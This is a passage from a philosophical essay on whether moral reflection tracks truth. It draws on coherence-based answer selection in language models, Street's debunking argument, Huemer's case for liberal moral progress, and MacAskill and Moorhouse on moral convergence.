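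Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the set's probability under the model's prior. That probability is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The most coherent set can differ from the set made by choosing the most likely answer to each question separately. In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% split evenly between four combinations: mustard or some other sauce on burgers, with ketchup or some other sauce on fries. Mayonnaise is the least likely choice for burgers alone, at 30% against 35% for each alternative, and the same is true of fries. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, at 30% against 17.5% for each of the others.

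To find coherent answers, the model redraws one answer at a time, given all the others. This is Gibbs sampling, the computing method that also describes a chain of Bayesian samplers. In the long run, the share of each set of answers is proportional to

P(set)<sup>*β*</sup>

where *β* controls how strongly each step favours likelier answers. If every combination of sauces is at least barely possible, mayonnaise on both has a long-run share of 30% when *β* is 1, 42% when it is 2 and 98% when it is 10. The process therefore returns the prior or exaggerates it, as chains of samplers and maximisers do. Qiu and colleagues treat debate between two copies of a model as the simplest case, in which each side revises its argument in response to the other's.

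The maths answers improved because the model's prior already contained information about mathematics. Suppose the true answer to a moral question is mayonnaise on both. Someone who judged burgers and fries separately would get both wrong, but could get both right by looking for the most coherent pair. So Street's comparison with contaminated tools is too pessimistic if our judgments, taken together, carry some information about moral truth. But if the true answer is mustard and ketchup, the same search would lead someone who began with two correct answers to give up both.

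### What a guarantee would require in ethics

Qiu and colleagues also prove guarantees for a learner who has some labelled answers, meaning questions for which the correct answer is known. The learner looks for a complete set of answers that fits the labels and is also probable under the prior. If there are *N* labelled answers, their formula implies with 95% confidence that the share of correct answers will be at least

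1 − √((4*b* + 11.5) / *N*)

Here *b* measures how surprising the true set of answers is under the prior, in bits. A *b* of 10 means the prior gives that set a probability of 1 in 1,024, and each further bit halves the probability. With 1,000 labelled answers, the guarantee is 77% when *b* is 10 and 36% when *b* is 100. When *b* is 300, or when there are no labelled answers, the formula gives no guarantee.

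Their main result, Theorem 5.5, is that among methods that penalise improbable sets of answers in this way, the one with the best guarantee uses the prior that most closely matches the source of the true answers. For a language model answering factual questions, the best available prior is usually the model itself, since it has learned from an enormous amount of text. Qiu and colleagues stress that the result concerns guaranteed accuracy in very unlucky cases, and that a method with a better guarantee can still do worse in practice. They offer only a conjecture about when coherence alone, without a separate check against the labels, would do as well.

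In ethics, nobody has a list of answers that can be checked independently. We could use our most confident judgments, such as that cruelty is wrong, as labels, but these come from the same dispositions that the sceptic doubts. A model trained on human writing has a prior that approximates what people say about morality, so making its answers cohere should produce a well-organised version of some common human view. The theorem connects that view to moral truth only if human opinion is already close to the truth.

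Qiu and colleagues require the true set of answers to be more probable than a typical set drawn from the prior, though not necessarily the most probable. Otherwise, the search may end at a view that is coherent but false. Without labels, this condition is not enough. Suppose a person gives one complete moral view a probability of 40%, another 35%, and 25 others 1% each. The view at 35% is far more probable than the average one, but a person who looks only for coherence will choose the view at 40%, even if the one at 35% is true.

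Answers can also become more coherent without becoming more accurate. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly revised its answers to 12 scientific and four emotional questions, and ended up answering the scientific questions in the same style as the emotional ones. It described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers chose this example as the clearest of three such tests, so it may not be typical.

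### Where fresh moral evidence might come from

Reflection could move people beyond their priors if they had a source of new moral evidence, just as learners move beyond theirs when they pass on their whole posterior and keep observing the world. Qiu and colleagues suggest that defences of slavery failed because they did not fit new observations, and give the idea of universal human rights as an example of such an observation. But a new idea differs from an observation because it may only introduce people to a principle they had never considered, or show them that two of their beliefs conflict, and they still have to decide which belief to give up.

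An experience or intuition is evidence for a moral claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Huemer thinks some intuitions meet this condition (*A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, 2016). People can know some truths, such as those of mathematics, without observing them, and he argues that whatever makes this possible may also let them recognise some moral truths. He thinks recognising moral truths is difficult and that perhaps only a small minority of moral beliefs amount to knowledge.

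If Huemer is right, each new case can provide fresh evidence, even though the reflector supplies the judgment. Suppose intuitions about cases are right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. If 60 cases support a principle and 40 count against it, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of 1.5<sup>20</sup>, or about 3,300. But if all the intuitions come from a single disposition that has a 60% chance of being sound, even 100 cases that all support the principle raise the odds only by a factor of 1.5, the same as one case would. A philosopher cannot find out which situation they are in by inventing more trolley cases.

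### The trend towards liberal values

Huemer also points to history. Between 1300 and today, the murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year to about three. Every country has now outlawed slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are today. Huemer takes these changes as signs that people increasingly accept the equality and dignity of persons and reject needless violence. He argues that the best explanation for this trend is that these liberal values are correct.

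Huemer thinks evolution cannot explain the trend toward liberal values. If these values helped people reproduce, they should have spread long before recorded history. If they only recently became useful, genes could not have changed quickly enough, since explicit racism was respectable in the United States until the 1960s. An inborn tendency to become liberal once rich and secure would not explain the trend either, because the aristocrats of the past were both, and they oppressed everyone else. Random cultural change is also a poor explanation, because in nearly every society attitudes to slavery, war, torture and women's rights all moved in a direction that fits one coherent outlook. Huemer compares this to astronomers in different countries coming to agree on the age of the Earth.

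But a shared bias can also move many chains in the same direction, as it did in the experiments with bars and sliders. A shared preference for simple principles could lead people who accept equality on one issue to extend it to others, which would explain why the changes fit together. Huemer replies to part of this objection by arguing that liberal values conflict with the biases we would expect from genes and culture, such as favouring one's own group. But people have other dispositions, such as sympathy and a dislike of being dominated, and the trend may reflect their growing influence.

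A bias that people have always shared can explain such a recent trend only if something changed to give it more influence. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that liberal societies may do better economically after industrialisation, or that global trade may reward conformity. The trend may also be a historical accident, and modern values might be more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Realists also have to explain why people took so long to discover the truth. Huemer answers that moral knowledge can take societies centuries to accumulate.

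The number of countries in the trend also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the countries influenced each other. Britain pressed others to end the slave trade. In 1890, after pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of. Huemer finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved the other way, but MacAskill and Moorhouse cite factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and killed more than 70 billion land animals in 2025. They also point out that anyone who calls the trend progress is judging it by values that the trend helped to produce.

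### If the dispositions are the target

Antirealists can accept that reflection leads us back to our existing dispositions and deny that this is a problem. On one version of their view, often called idealising subjectivism, what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value after ideal reflection. Evolution cannot have led people away from moral truth if that truth depends on attitudes evolution helped to create. People can still make mistakes, since their present opinions may differ from those they would hold after ideal reflection. Street thinks antirealism avoids her dilemma in this way.

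If what is right for a person is whatever they would believe after ideal reflection, that reflection has to have a definite result. A person whose reflection keeps switching between two moral views, as a chain of samplers would, has no final view. We could call the more common view right for that person, or say that both carry some weight for them, but we can't tell from the chain which rule to use. If the chain instead has several sinks, views it never leaves once it reaches them, the person's final view may depend on an accident such as which book they read first.

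It is also hard to say which kind of reflection is ideal without arguing in a circle. We cannot choose the kind that best finds the truth, because on this view there is no truth until we have chosen. We could use the kind the person now prefers, but their preferences may conflict, and they may be as mistaken about how to reflect as about anything else. We could ask their ideal self only if we already knew which self was ideal. The approval of people who have gone through a process is not enough either, because the process may have shaped the values they judge it by. If a year in a monastery taught people to value obedience, and a year on a trading floor taught them to value competition, each group might sincerely recommend its own training.

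Full information may not settle the matter either. Two people who know all the facts can still disagree about whether to give up an intuition for a simpler principle, as simulated reflectors did when their models used different weights. An all-knowing version of someone might also care about things that person cannot understand today. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that many people would regard such a self as an unwelcome alien and ignore its advice.

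A weaker form of the view survives these problems. If every plausible way of reflecting would lead a person to condemn torture for fun, they have good reason to defer to that result. Where the results differ, the person has to decide which kind of reflection to trust, and so partly chooses their values instead of discovering them.

### Would people agree?

*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that whether people would converge is separate from whether there is a moral truth. An antirealist may expect all humans to reach the same view because they are alike, and a realist may expect many people never to find the truth. The essay also raises the question of whether only one series of arguments could bring everyone to agree. If several could, people might all accept one view even though they would have been just as happy with a different one after hearing other arguments.

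We have some reasons to expect agreement. People who change their minds after long thought often believe that their reasons would have persuaded their earlier selves, and they tend to take seriously the views of others who have thought longer. Different societies also face similar problems. A society devoted to its ancestors and a society devoted to music would both struggle to build their shrines and concert halls without rules against theft. Evolution has repeatedly produced wings and eyes in distantly related animals, and people reflecting on morality might likewise reach the same solutions from different starting points.

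MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would go far enough. People with different ultimate values can agree on health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. With more advanced technology, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfying preferences might try to create very different kinds of lives. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people who agree now to two walkers who are still close together ten metres from their shared starting point, but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

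This comparison leaves out any pull toward a shared view. Suppose two people's views each change independently and at random by one unit in each round of reflection. The typical distance between them is about 14 units after 100 rounds and 141 after 10,000. But if each round also moves both people a tenth of the way toward a view that attracts them both, they typically stay about three units apart however long they reflect. Long reflection therefore need not drive people apart, though a shared pull would not make them agree exactly.

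MacAskill and Moorhouse think nearly exact agreement matters because only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Even two people who want to maximise happiness would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best and what kinds of minds can have them. If a complete view requires 20 separate choices and two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, they have only a 12% chance of agreeing on all of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people are more likely to agree on moral beliefs if moral realism is true, but the correct view may then seem so strange that people refuse to act on it. People could still agree on many less demanding questions, such as whether slavery is wrong.

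### Whose agreement would be evidence?

Agreement between reflectors is evidence that reflection tracks moral truth only to the extent that they would be unlikely to agree if it didn't. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that reflection tracks moral truth, and that if it does, two reflectors would agree 90% of the time. If reflection only returns people's dispositions, two people from the same culture might still agree 80% of the time, so their agreement raises the probability that reflection tracks the truth from 20% to 22%. If two reflectors with unrelated dispositions would agree by chance only 10% of the time, their agreement raises it to 69%.

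Such reflectors are hard to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest asking whether aliens and AIs would converge with humans. Today's language models are a poor test because they learned from human writing and their developers trained them for similar purposes. It is therefore not very surprising that six of them all wrote honesty, clarity and curiosity into their own instructions. A better test would use systems that had never learned from human moral opinions, but they would need another way to understand what a moral question is.

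Even agreement with aliens might not be independent evidence of moral truth. If they also evolved in groups, selection may have favoured cooperation among them for the same reasons as among our ancestors. Unlike eyes, which evolved many times because there is light to detect, rules about returning favours may evolve many times because they help groups survive, whether or not the rules are true. Agreement about how to treat beings that can offer nothing in return, such as animals on another species' farms, would be harder to explain this way.
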